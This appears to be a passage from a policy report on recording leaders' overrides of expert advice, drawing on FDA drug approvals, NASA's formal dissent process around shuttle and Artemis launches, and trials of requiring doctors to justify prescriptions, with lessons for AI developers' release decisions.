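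Unger was still objecting two days before the ruling, when he told Califf in a note that it was important "for the regulatory record to reflect" that Woodcock's conclusion had no scientific basis, according to BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta’s DMD Drug*. The FDA approved eteplirsen on September 19 and published Califf's ruling the same day (Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction*). The appeal had delayed the approval by about two months and brought in people independent of both sides, neither of which publishing the ruling could do, because it came after the decision.

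### What later trials found

The follow-up study that the FDA required for eteplirsen tested whether higher doses worked better, but not whether the drug slowed the disease overall, BioPharma Dive reported. The study therefore could not settle the argument over the drug. This was a serious weakness because Woodcock had defended accepting uncertainty partly on the grounds that confirmatory trials would follow. The European Union's drug regulator declined to recommend eteplirsen in 2018.

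The FDA later approved two related Sarepta drugs for boys with different mutations, Vyondys in 2019 and Amondys in 2021, because they too increased dystrophin. Unger had warned in 2016 that eteplirsen would set a precedent for this kind of approval. The FDA had at first rejected Vyondys, but Sarepta appealed, and Peter Stein, who by then headed the FDA's office of new drugs, sided with the company over Unger's objections (Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*).

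In November 2025, Sarepta announced the results of a placebo-controlled trial of both drugs in 225 boys. After 96 weeks, treated boys climbed a short staircase an average of 0.05 steps per second faster than those given a placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs*. The company argued that missed doses and inactivity during the pandemic had obscured a benefit.

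This result weakens Woodcock's inference that a small increase in dystrophin is likely to help, but it does not prove that eteplirsen fails in the boys it was designed for. The FDA plans to decide by February 28, 2027, whether to give the two related drugs full approval (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval* (2026)). If it refuses, it could withdraw them from the market, more than seven years after it approved Vyondys.

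### Elevidys

Sarepta also developed Elevidys, a one-time gene therapy that makes muscle cells produce a miniature version of dystrophin. A different FDA center, the one for vaccines and gene therapies, reviewed it under its director, Peter Marks. In 2023, the clinical, statistical and pharmacology teams all recommended rejecting it. An exploratory analysis of part of a trial had found favorable results in four- and five-year-olds, but the teams thought these were insufficient (Citeline's *Sarepta’s Elevidys*).

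Marks approved it for that age group in June 2023, and his memo appeared the next day. He wrote that the miniature protein was associated with better outcomes. An advisory committee had voted 8 to 6 in favor, though he noted that some of the advisers who voted yes had doubted the strength of the evidence (FDAnews' *CBER Director Says Muscular Dystrophy Gene Therapy Deserved Accelerated Approval*).

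A larger trial in 125 boys then missed its main goal. Treated boys scored 0.65 points higher than the placebo group on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. MedCity News reported that the reviewers concluded the data did "not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness" in boys of any age who could walk. The randomized trials had included only patients who could walk.

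In June 2024 Marks nonetheless gave Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. He relied on other measurements from the trial, such as how quickly boys could stand up from the floor. Such measurements can reveal a benefit that the main one misses, but they also give an ineffective treatment more chances to look effective. An ineffective treatment tested on six independent measures, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, will look effective on at least one about 26 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). The trial's measures were related, so this figure is only a rough guide. The FDA's clinical review recorded that Marks was "overriding" its recommendation, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed both approvals.

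In March 2025 Sarepta disclosed that a 16-year-old had died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, and in June it reported the death of a 15-year-old. Neither patient could walk. In July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused at first but agreed within days. A week later the agency let it resume shipments for patients who could walk. In November 2025 the FDA limited the approval to patients who can walk and required its most serious type of warning, for liver injury and liver failure.

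The reviewers' main objection was that Elevidys had not been shown to work, so they did not exactly predict these deaths. But a treatment with serious risks is justified only if patients benefit. If Marks had followed their advice in 2024, doctors could not have routinely prescribed it to teenagers who could not walk. Sarepta now wants to offer it to them again and is testing whether sirolimus, an immune-suppressing drug, makes it safer. It expects the first results from the full group in early 2027 (Sarepta Therapeutics (2026)).

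### Vaccines that a leader restricted

Marks left the FDA in the spring of 2025 after a conflict with Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. over vaccines. His successor, Vinay Prasad, had publicly criticized the Elevidys approvals as too lenient. Within weeks Prasad was also overruling staff, but to impose tighter restrictions.

In May 2025, the FDA approved Covid-19 vaccines from Novavax and Moderna. Staff had supported broader use from the age of 12, but Prasad limited both vaccines to people aged 65 and over and to younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk. He argued in memos that most Americans now had some immunity and severe illness had become less common, so rare harms, such as inflammation of the heart muscle, could outweigh the benefits for healthy younger people. The FDA published the memos that summer, and journalists reported that he had overruled his reviewers.

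An AI executive who overrides safety advice will usually do so to release a model sooner, but a leader can also be more cautious than the specialists. A company that recorded only decisions to release would miss these cases, which are also harder to evaluate later. Investigators can examine the death of a boy who received a gene therapy, but nobody can identify which hospital patients would have stayed well if the FDA had approved a vaccine for them.

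A dispute in February 2026 left less of an official record. Prasad signed a letter in which the center refused to review Moderna's application for a new flu vaccine. The health news site STAT reported that he acted over the objections of staff, including the head of the vaccine office, who had written a memo in favor of a review. The law did not require the FDA to publish that memo because the agency had not approved the vaccine. Moderna published the refusal letter, and about a week later, after meeting with the company, the FDA agreed to review the vaccine. Moderna had also revised its proposal, so publicity may not have been the main reason for the reversal, but the disclosure came while the decision could still change.

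### When a leader may be right to overrule

Reviewers and leaders can agree on the evidence and still disagree about what to do. Woodcock told the advisory committee that the FDA works hard to avoid approving a drug that does not work, but gives little thought to the opposite mistake of rejecting one that does. Patients suffer most of the harm from the second mistake, and those with a fatal disease can't wait for a better trial.

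Suppose everyone agrees that a drug has a 20 percent chance of working. If it works, the benefit to patients is 10, and if it doesn't, the harm to them is 1. Approving it is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so a leader could reasonably approve it even though it will probably fail. If the drug turns out to damage the liver and the harm from failure rises to 3, approval is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4, and the leader should no longer approve it. A reviewer's finding that the drug has not been shown to work is correct in both cases.

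Leaders may also see things that reviewers of a single product do not, such as how the agency treats similar diseases. Woodcock had 30 years of experience at the FDA and thought its reviewers had long been too conservative about accelerated approval. The term "reasonably likely" has no precise legal definition, so applying it requires judgment.

Borio replied that approvals based on weak evidence do harm beyond the individual patient, because they discourage companies from developing better drugs and encourage them to apply before doing the necessary research. The argument for flexibility also depends on someone finding out later whether the leader was right. Woodcock expected confirmatory studies, but her agency did not require one that could answer that question for eteplirsen.

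This defense applies equally to Prasad, who also weighed the same evidence differently from his staff and explained why in writing. Someone who thinks Woodcock was entitled to overrule her reviewers cannot object to his decisions merely because they were restrictive. A better test is whether the leader heard the staff before deciding, answered their strongest objection and arranged to learn from the result. Woodcock largely answered the strongest objection but did poorly on the other two.

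### What publication did

Overrides continued after publication. Woodcock's memo and Unger's appeal became public in 2016, and Marks overruled reviewers on a treatment from the same company for the same disease in 2023 and again in 2024. Publication may still have discouraged other leaders, since abandoned overrides aren't counted here or among British ministers. But Woodcock, Marks and Prasad all worked under the 2007 law and could expect outsiders to read their reasons.

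The published criticism also did not obviously damage their careers. Woodcock became acting commissioner in 2021. Marks kept his job for almost two years after his first Elevidys decision, and lost it over vaccines. A director who saw this would have had little reason to fear the consequences of a signed memo.

There are some signs that the override became a standard procedure. In 2016, Unger believed that no center director had ever overruled both a review team and an advisory committee on whether a drug worked. Seven years later, Marks gave his memo the same title as Woodcock's, *Center Director Decisional Memo*, and opened it in almost the same way, by stating that he was explaining the center's final decision and had read the staff's reviews. A familiar memo format makes leaders more likely to give reasons, but it may also make overruling people feel less exceptional.

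It is harder to judge how publication affects the reasons directors give. Both Woodcock and Marks engaged with the data and admitted weaknesses, which they might not have done in a private note. But a director who expects publication also has an incentive to give only reasons that the law recognizes. The law doesn't recognize a company's need for money, and Woodcock mentioned that need only in her interview with the board.

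Outsiders benefited most from the disclosures. Public Citizen could quote the FDA's own scientists against Marks, and doctors could read why the reviewers doubted a drug before prescribing it. Anthem, a large health insurer, declined to cover eteplirsen within weeks of its approval, although the committee's public vote alone might have persuaded it. Researchers can also study disagreements across many drugs. One team found them in about a quarter of the files for novel approvals. Of the 155 disagreements it found, 137 were between different disciplines or involved leadership, and the other 18 were among reviewers in the same discipline, according to TechTarget.

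The FDA has since made such research harder by merging the separate reviews of each discipline into a single document for many drugs. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Integrated Review Doc* reported that drug companies themselves wanted the agency to keep the detail. A merged review can still satisfy the 2007 law if it mentions each disagreement and how it was resolved. But readers may no longer know how strongly a particular reviewer objected, and a reviewer who has to agree on the text with colleagues may accept milder wording than she would have used alone.

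## Formal dissent before space shuttle launches

The NASA officials who decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 did not know that engineers had advised against it in writing the night before. NASA now lets anyone who objects to a decision take the objection to the head of the agency. Before a shuttle flight in 2006, two senior officials wrote "no-go" on the launch paperwork, and NASA published their notes before the launch.

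### The Challenger recommendation

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. On January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature might be about 26°F at launch the next morning. On the coldest earlier launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and soot had blown past the first seal. Rubber is stiffer when cold, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

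In a telephone conference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented a written recommendation not to launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the company's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately but took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

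Lund later testified that the engineers, who normally had to prove that the motor was ready, had ended up trying to prove that it would fail. They could not, because they had no data from such cold weather. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision "were unaware" of the written recommendation against launching and of the engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. After an earlier call that day, Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager, had suggested alerting the shuttle program manager. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, testified that he had decided against it.

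In July 1985, NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of damage to the O-rings, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. The launch officials above him also did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The paperwork for Challenger's readiness reviews was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem.

Better communication might not have stopped the launch. Hardy and Mulloy heard the engineers' whole case and were not persuaded. The officials above them might have reacted the same way, but they never had the chance to decide. As with the emailed warnings at OpenAI, the objection was in writing, but the people who received it could settle the matter among themselves.

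### How a dissent rises through NASA

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven after foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing during launch. In March 2007 the agency issued requirements for space flight projects that included a procedure for dissent (NASA, 2007). NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* explains that dissenting views had sometimes not reached decision-makers at the right level.

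The wording below comes from NASA (2024), a version of the requirements that took effect in December 2024 with an expiration date one year later. A team member can accept a decision, object to it but still "fully support" it, or lodge what NASA calls a Formal Dissent. A Formal Dissent is for a substantive disagreement that the person considers important enough for higher-level managers to review. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of training slides, keeps ordinary differences of opinion out of the record by excluding milder remarks such as "The other alternative is better."

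If time permits, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, each position with its reasons and consequences, and their recommendations. A representative of each side must approve the text, so a manager cannot weaken the objection before passing it up. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. In an emergency, the two sides can present the dispute orally and write it down afterward.

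Management must then document its decision and give it to the dissenter, and the decision becomes part of the project's record. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal level by level, as far as the NASA administrator. None of the AI developers' published rules gives a safety employee a comparable right to a written answer.

Specialists called technical authorities guide dissenters through the process. They cover engineering, safety, and health, and project managers cannot influence them through their funding. However, a project's manager must agree to the appointment of its engineering authority. When a risk could injure people, those who will face it must formally consent to it, and the responsible manager must formally accept it. An AI developer could not get such consent from everyone its model might harm.

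NASA tries to resolve a dissent before acting, but a manager who thinks it best for the project can inform the next level up and then "proceed at risk" while the appeal continues. Unlike a British official, who can hold up spending until the minister signs a direction, a NASA dissenter cannot necessarily hold up a project.

Under these rules, notice of a formal dissent from Mulloy's position in 1986 would have had to go at least one level above Mulloy's boss, Reinartz. But Boisjoly might not have raised one. He testified that he had had his say and accepted management's right to decide, which sounds more like disagreeing but supporting the decision than formally dissenting. He also worked for a contractor, and the rules cover contractors only as far as their contracts provide.

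It is hard to tell how often the procedure changes a decision. The training slides refer to numerous examples of dissents that led to improvements. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found few public success stories from dissent channels across federal agencies (*Stifling Dissent*). Both could be right if most successes are never made public. NASA's chief engineer has told each of the agency's centers, in a memo, to keep a list of formal dissents and the level of management each one reached. Totals from those lists would help answer the question, much as a log of British officials' private warnings would.

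### Two "no-go" votes on Discovery

In June 2006, NASA was preparing Discovery for STS-121, the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident. A one-pound piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during the first, a year earlier, and engineers had since removed the part that shed it. The greatest remaining concern was the 34 "ice-frost ramps", pieces of foam that kept ice from forming on the tank's brackets. A redesigned shape did worse than the old one in wind tunnel tests, so managers kept the old design for the next few flights.

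NASA's risk chart rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic". According to *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006), this meant that foam from the ramps would probably cause catastrophic damage at some point in the life of the shuttle program if NASA never redesigned them. Spaceflight Now reported that no shuttle had previously flown with a system formally classified as an "unacceptable risk".

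After a two-day review that ended on June 17, chief engineer Chris Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor voted to wait for a redesign. Both crossed out the printed words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" on the Certificate of Flight Readiness that each had to sign. Scolese wrote by hand, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle", and added that he would not appeal because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station. O'Connor wrote that he too was "no go", but that he had "no intention to appeal" the administrator's "risk acceptance" and concurred with proceeding.

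These notes fall somewhere between the second and third choices in NASA's current rules. Scolese and O'Connor put their disagreement on the record but let the decision stand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, O'Connor said he voted "no-go" partly to make sure the decision went up to Michael Griffin, the NASA administrator. The vote achieved that aim, and Griffin, who had final authority, made the decision knowing who objected and why.

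Griffin gave his reasons publicly. He did not accept that the ramps were as dangerous as the chart indicated, and he did not think they directly threatened the crew, because NASA could inspect the shuttle for damage in orbit. He also wanted to finish building the space station before the shuttle retired in 2010, and a delay would have left less time. Scolese and O'Connor agreed that the astronauts could return safely, but they wrote in a joint statement, *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006), that NASA should redesign the ramps before launching.

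The disagreement was mainly about the risk of losing a shuttle, because if an inspection found serious damage, the crew would move into the station and wait for a second shuttle, which NASA was preparing for a rescue. O'Connor said that putting nine people on the station would be "a real stress" and that they would not be home yet, according to *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*. He still felt he had been heard, and saw no need to "throw down my badge".

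NASA posted the certificate on its website on June 20, 11 days before the planned launch. Congress, the press and outside engineers could read the objections while Griffin still had time to reconsider, but he did not change his mind. Bad weather delayed the launch to July 4, and Discovery landed safely on July 17.

### What a safe flight proves

The safe landing did not show that Griffin was right, because the "probable/catastrophic" rating covered the whole remaining program. Even someone who accepted the rating would have expected any one flight to return safely.

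Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dissenters put the chance of losing Discovery at 2 percent, Griffin put it at 0.5 percent, and an outsider considered the two estimates equally likely to be correct. The chance of a safe flight was then 98 percent by the dissenters' estimate and 99.5 percent by Griffin's. After a safe landing, the outsider should lower the chance that the dissenters were right from 50 percent to 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.995), or about 49.6 percent. Lowering it to 25 percent would take more than 70 safe flights, and the shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years.

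A crash would have been much stronger evidence. On these numbers, it would have raised the chance that the dissenters were right to 80 percent, because a crash was four times as likely on their estimate. It would not have proved that Griffin decided badly, because a reasonable decision can have a terrible outcome.

Shuttles had returned with damaged O-rings several times before the Challenger accident in 1986. According to the commission, managers at NASA and Thiokol did not see at first that the joint was faulty, did not repair it once they knew, and eventually accepted the danger as a normal part of flying. Each safe return made the next waiver easier to justify, even though the damage was a warning.

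Engineers can learn more from the condition of the vehicle than from its return. For example, they can count the pieces of foam that came off and compare the number with their predictions. Griffin's decision also deserves credit because, before the launch, he had heard the objection, answered it and made a plan in case he was wrong.

At a briefing before a later shuttle flight, NASA said that Scolese and O'Connor were both "go". However, two dissenting opinions, one each from the Johnson and Marshall space centers, called for the ramps to be redesigned as soon as possible, according to a transcript on SpaceRef.

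### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA faced a similar question before Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the moon in April 2026. The heat shield on their Orion capsule was nearly identical to the one on Artemis I, a 2022 flight without a crew. NASA's inspector general reported more than 100 places where the earlier shield's protective material had worn away differently than expected (NASA OIG, 2024). Engineers found that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. In December 2024, NASA decided to keep the shield and bring the capsule back at a steeper angle, which would cut the time under heavy heating from 14 minutes to 8.

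The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher. He argued that NASA's computer model could not predict how cracks grow, so nobody could be sure the new path would be safe. Dan Rasky, who had worked on heat shields at NASA for more than 30 years, also opposed flying with a crew (Wattles (2026), in *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft*). Both had left the agency by the launch. The dissent procedure is for members of NASA's teams, so neither could use it to force a written answer.

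A team of outside reviewers had checked NASA's investigation. Its chair said every conclusion was unanimous, although two people had at first been strongly opposed to flying the shield as built (*After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*). Camarda (2026), in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, writes that the chair told the team early that there would be no dissenting opinions. The tests may have persuaded the two opponents, but a report that everyone must agree on cannot record a minority view. NASA published the report with heavy redactions, so outsiders could not see how the team had answered the early objections.

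On January 8, 2026, Jared Isaacman, NASA's new administrator, brought critics and the agency's engineers together for more than three hours and let two reporters attend. Berger (2026), *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?*, is one reporter's account of the meeting. Isaacman began by saying that he accepted the decision to fly. The engineers then presented data that NASA had not made public, including tests of what would happen if large pieces of the shield came off. The structure underneath survived those tests, which gave the crew a fallback, somewhat as the space station did in 2006.

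Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had said weeks earlier that he would be reluctant to fly on Orion, but he left the meeting willing to do so. Camarda was not convinced and complained that he had not been allowed to present his case. Berger, whose account is more favorable to NASA, wrote that Camarda argued with the presenters throughout and thanked the leaders at the end. In both accounts, Isaacman was explaining a decision he had already made.

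At the Artemis II flight readiness review in March, which the astronauts joined remotely, NASA's associate administrator asked for dissenting views and waited. "There were none," said John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission's management team, according to KWBU's *Artemis II leaders unanimously vote to move forward with mission in April* (2026). The public record therefore contains no formal dissent against launching and nothing like the handwritten notes of 2006.

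Engineers may have used the procedure much earlier. Camarda writes that after a test flight in December 2014, they filed a dissenting opinion against replacing the shield's honeycomb structure with blocks, and that program leaders dismissed it. NASA has said the honeycomb structure had cracked during manufacturing and was weaker than expected, so the leaders had reasons for the change. If Camarda is right, the most important dissent came more than a decade before the crew flew, when changing the design would have been far easier.

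| | Challenger, 1986 | Discovery, 2006 | Artemis II, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main objectors | Engineers at the contractor | NASA's chief engineer and safety chief | Former NASA employees |
| Did the final decision-makers know? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public information before launch | Nothing about the objection | Both "no-go" notes and a joint statement | Redacted review, press reports and critics' own statements |
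| Fallback | None | Shelter on the space station | Structure under the heat shield |

The silence in March may have reflected real agreement. NASA had spent more than two years on tests, and Berger reports that the four astronauts doubted the plan at first but came to accept it. But Camarda says that NASA employees and contractors were afraid to contradict the program in public, and that Rasky would not give a television interview until he retired. People who are afraid to speak to reporters might still object in a meeting, though this is harder in front of senior managers who have already announced their confidence.

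The capsule splashed down safely on April 10. In October, NASA reported nine places where the shield had lost charred material, compared with 103 on Artemis I (EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026)). This comparison is much better evidence than the safe landing alone because it tests a specific disagreement. NASA had predicted that the steeper path would reduce the damage, but Camarda expected it to help little because he calculated that 40 to 45 percent of the larger pieces had broken off Artemis I early in its descent. NASA was right about that, though the comparison is less informative about his other objection, that the agency's model could not rule out a rare but much worse failure.

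## Experiments on whether having to justify a decision changes it

Nobody knows what Janet Woodcock at the FDA or Michael Griffin at NASA would have decided if they had not had to explain themselves. Researchers can get closer to an answer by requiring only some people to justify their decisions and comparing them with the rest. They have not tried this on executives who release AI models. The best evidence comes from doctors, who make the same kind of decision often enough for researchers to count their choices.

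### Doctors who had to explain an antibiotic

Antibiotics do not work against viruses, but doctors often prescribe them for colds, flu and acute bronchitis. Meeker and colleagues tested three ways to discourage this among 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles (*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, 2016). All the clinicians received education about the prescribing guidelines, and the researchers randomly assigned each practice to get between zero and three of the interventions for 18 months.

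The intervention closest to an override record was a software prompt that asked doctors to type a reason when they ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses. The reason then appeared in the patient's record. If a doctor typed nothing, the record showed "No justification given" instead. Doctors could avoid either entry by canceling the order, but they didn't need anyone's permission to go ahead.

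The share of these visits that ended in an antibiotic prescription fell from 23.2 to 5.2 percent at practices with the prompt and from 24.1 to 13.1 percent at practices without any of the interventions. Most of the improvement would probably have happened without the prompt, perhaps because the doctors had just studied the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. The prompt accounts for about 7 percentage points of the drop, which is still a lot given that the comparison practices ended at 13 percent.

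This design avoids the main weakness of the counts of ministerial directions, which leave out the plans that ministers dropped. The researchers could see what every doctor prescribed, so their results included doctors who canceled an order rather than explain it.

The effect faded after the prompt was removed. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, the researchers followed the practices for another year, covering 7,489 visits. Prescribing rose from 6.1 to 10.2 percent among doctors who had seen the prompt and fell from 14.2 to 11.8 percent in the control group. The gap shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

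Another intervention had a more lasting effect. Doctors who had received monthly emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers still prescribed significantly less than the control group a year after the emails stopped. The researchers suggested that doctors may quickly have noticed that the prompts were gone, whereas the comparison may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves. If executives respond in the same way, they will probably become less cautious once a company stops requiring them to record overrides.

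A smaller pilot of the same three interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found that none of them had a significant effect on unnecessary prescriptions. The overall rate fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent within a year, which left little room for one group to do better than another. The pilot therefore does not contradict the larger trial, but it shows how much doctors' prescribing can change during a study for reasons other than the interventions.

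### Better paperwork or fewer tests

Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, tried a similar prompt on different decisions. They randomly divided 60 practices (371 clinicians) in one Chicago-area health system into two equal groups. Clinicians in both groups received brief education. For 18 months, those in one group also saw on-screen warnings when they were about to order a test or treatment that guidelines advise against for older patients.

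Doctors who went ahead with a prostate cancer blood test or a urine test were asked for a reason, which appeared in the patient's record under the heading "Testing Justification". Doctors warned about overly aggressive diabetes treatment were not asked for a reason. The rates in the table are per 100 eligible patients, and the estimated effects are adjusted for other differences between the groups.

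| Decision | Reason requested | With warnings | Education only | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate test in men aged 76 and over | Yes | 32.0 to 28.5 | 28.2 to 32.4 | −8.7 |
| Urine test without a specific reason in women aged 65 and over | Yes | 33.7 to 24.2 | 27.3 to 24.9 | −5.5 |
| Diabetes overtreatment in patients aged 75 and over | No | 20.0 to 16.7 | 15.9 to 15.9 | −1.4 |

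The two decisions that required a reason changed most. But the trial can't isolate the effect of the written reason, because skipping a test is easier than changing a patient's treatment, and the warnings also described possible harms and what other doctors did. Persell and colleagues cite an earlier trial that found no significant reduction from alerts that only repeated the guidelines, without asking for reasons. But they also cite a nonrandomized study at a veterans' health system in Los Angeles, in which a simple recommendation reduced prostate testing.

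Another weakness of the urine result is that some of the improvement was probably in record-keeping. The researchers counted a test as unnecessary if the doctor had not recorded a relevant symptom or diagnosis, so a doctor could improve her numbers by recording a symptom she would previously have left out. Among all women aged 65 and over, the warnings reduced urinalyses by only about 1 per 100. If an AI company tracked overrides "without a documented reason", executives could bring the number to zero by documenting a reason each time, without changing any decisions.

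HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that at follow-up, after the warnings had stopped, the improvement in urine testing had lasted but the improvement in prostate testing had not. One possible explanation is that doctors kept up the habit of recording symptoms, which is easier for them than refusing a test that a patient wants.

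Newer work gives more reason for caution. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* concerns six software tools meant to improve diabetes treatment in older adults. They raised adherence to the guidelines by about 5 percentage points in two pilot clinics but had no effect in the full trial. The tools included a reordered list of drugs and more visible recommendations, so the trial did not directly test justification, but it does show that a promising result at a few enthusiastic sites may disappear at larger scale.

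A more direct test may come from a trial of prompts about risky drug combinations in older patients. BiotechHunter's *Reducing High-Risk Geriatric Polypharmacy Via EHR Nudges R01 Trial* lists 786 participants and a May 2026 completion date for the main data. One prompt asks clinicians to give their reasons, and a separate one asks them to commit to discussing the drugs with the patient. If the researchers can compare the two, they may learn what effect the written reason has by itself.

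### Drug warnings that doctors dismiss

Hospital software also warns doctors about allergies, dangerous doses and drugs that interact badly. Doctors override most of these warnings, even where they have to give a reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found that doctors overrode 95.2 percent of 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017.

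The software required doctors to choose a reason from a menu and then offered a box for free text. But doctors chose the menu option "No Overridden Reason Selected" for 38 percent of overrides. They chose "Physician Approved Override" for another 43 percent, which gives no reason, since a physician approves every override. They typed in the box for only 0.3 percent of overrides, and about two-thirds of these entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

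Even so, two clinical pharmacists who reviewed 307 of the overrides judged 79 percent of them appropriate. Many alerts were a nuisance. For example, a doctor who combined warfarin tablets of different strengths to make up a 9-milligram dose could set off several warnings about duplicate drugs. But doctors who dismiss alerts all day may also dismiss the important ones. The pharmacists judged only 16 of 37 overrides appropriate when the warning was about a newly recorded drug allergy.

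The Riyadh hospitals were an extreme case, but doctors elsewhere also override many alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts. Reviewers judged 29 to 100 percent of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The most common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Either reason may be true and important, but a doctor in a hurry can give it for almost any prescription.

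The number of alerts seems to be a large part of the problem. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted fewer than 1 percent of them. The clinicians also received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccines. For each additional reminder per visit, they were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20 percent of her reminders would accept 14 percent if she got one more per visit, and about 10 percent if she got two more.

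Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received many at once or the same one repeatedly for the same patient. They did not find that clinicians gradually tired of a new reminder over its first months. The study was not an experiment, so some other difference between screens with many reminders and screens with few could partly explain the lower acceptance.

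Removing trivial alerts seems to help. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, whose software was set up to minimize unimportant warnings about drug interactions. Doctors accepted 40 percent of the 24,849 warnings that remained. Another option is to demand a written reason only for the most serious alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, found that this had proved feasible in single-site studies.

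### Why asking for a reason worked for antibiotics

The antibiotic prompt interrupted doctors far less often than the drug alerts did. The 7,489 follow-up visits work out to roughly 30 per clinician in a year, and the prompt would have appeared only if the doctor ordered an antibiotic. People can give more thought to a request they rarely see than to one of several warnings in a morning.

Doctors asked to justify antibiotics also had more reason to expect that someone would read what they wrote, because it went into the patient's record, where a colleague treating the same patient might see it. In the Riyadh system, a menu choice went into a database, and a doctor who typed "CCCC" presumably did not expect anyone to ask her about it.

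The difficulty of explaining also mattered, especially compared with the difficulty of complying. A doctor who wants to give antibiotics for a cold has to write a sentence that another doctor would recognize as weak, so canceling the order is easier. With a drug alert, choosing any reason on the menu is usually the quickest way to finish prescribing, while following the advice means finding another drug.

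Evidence from outside medicine also suggests that it matters who reads the justification. In March 2013, the New York Police Department suddenly ordered officers to explain in writing and in detail why they had stopped each suspect, and to give their supervisors a copy after every shift. Some officers believed that commanders were looking for reasons to punish them. Princeton University's *Police officers highly motivated by supervisor scrutiny* (2017) describes a study by Jonathan Mummolo, a political scientist at Princeton, of more than 3 million records of police encounters. After the order, officers made fewer stops on weak grounds, and a larger share of stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime.

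The order may have been a response to a legal brief filed one day earlier, which would have given officers little time to anticipate it. That makes it easier to attribute the sudden change to the order. But Mummolo had no randomly chosen group of officers who were exempt from the order, and the department was under legal pressure over its stops at the time. Officers could also have failed to record some weak stops, which would have improved the numbers even if their behavior hadn't improved.

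| | Antibiotic prompt | Drug alerts in Riyadh | New York police stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people wrote | A sentence | A menu choice, seldom any text | A detailed account |
| Likely reader | Anyone who opened the patient's record | Possibly nobody | A supervisor, after each shift |
| What happened | Prescribing fell about 7 points more than in the control group | Doctors overrode 95.2 percent of alerts | Stops more often produced evidence |

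### Justifying a decision before and after making it

Psychologists have studied accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others, in much more artificial settings. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research to determine when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves. It also helps if they don't know what the audience wants to hear, and if the audience cares more about how they decide than about the result.

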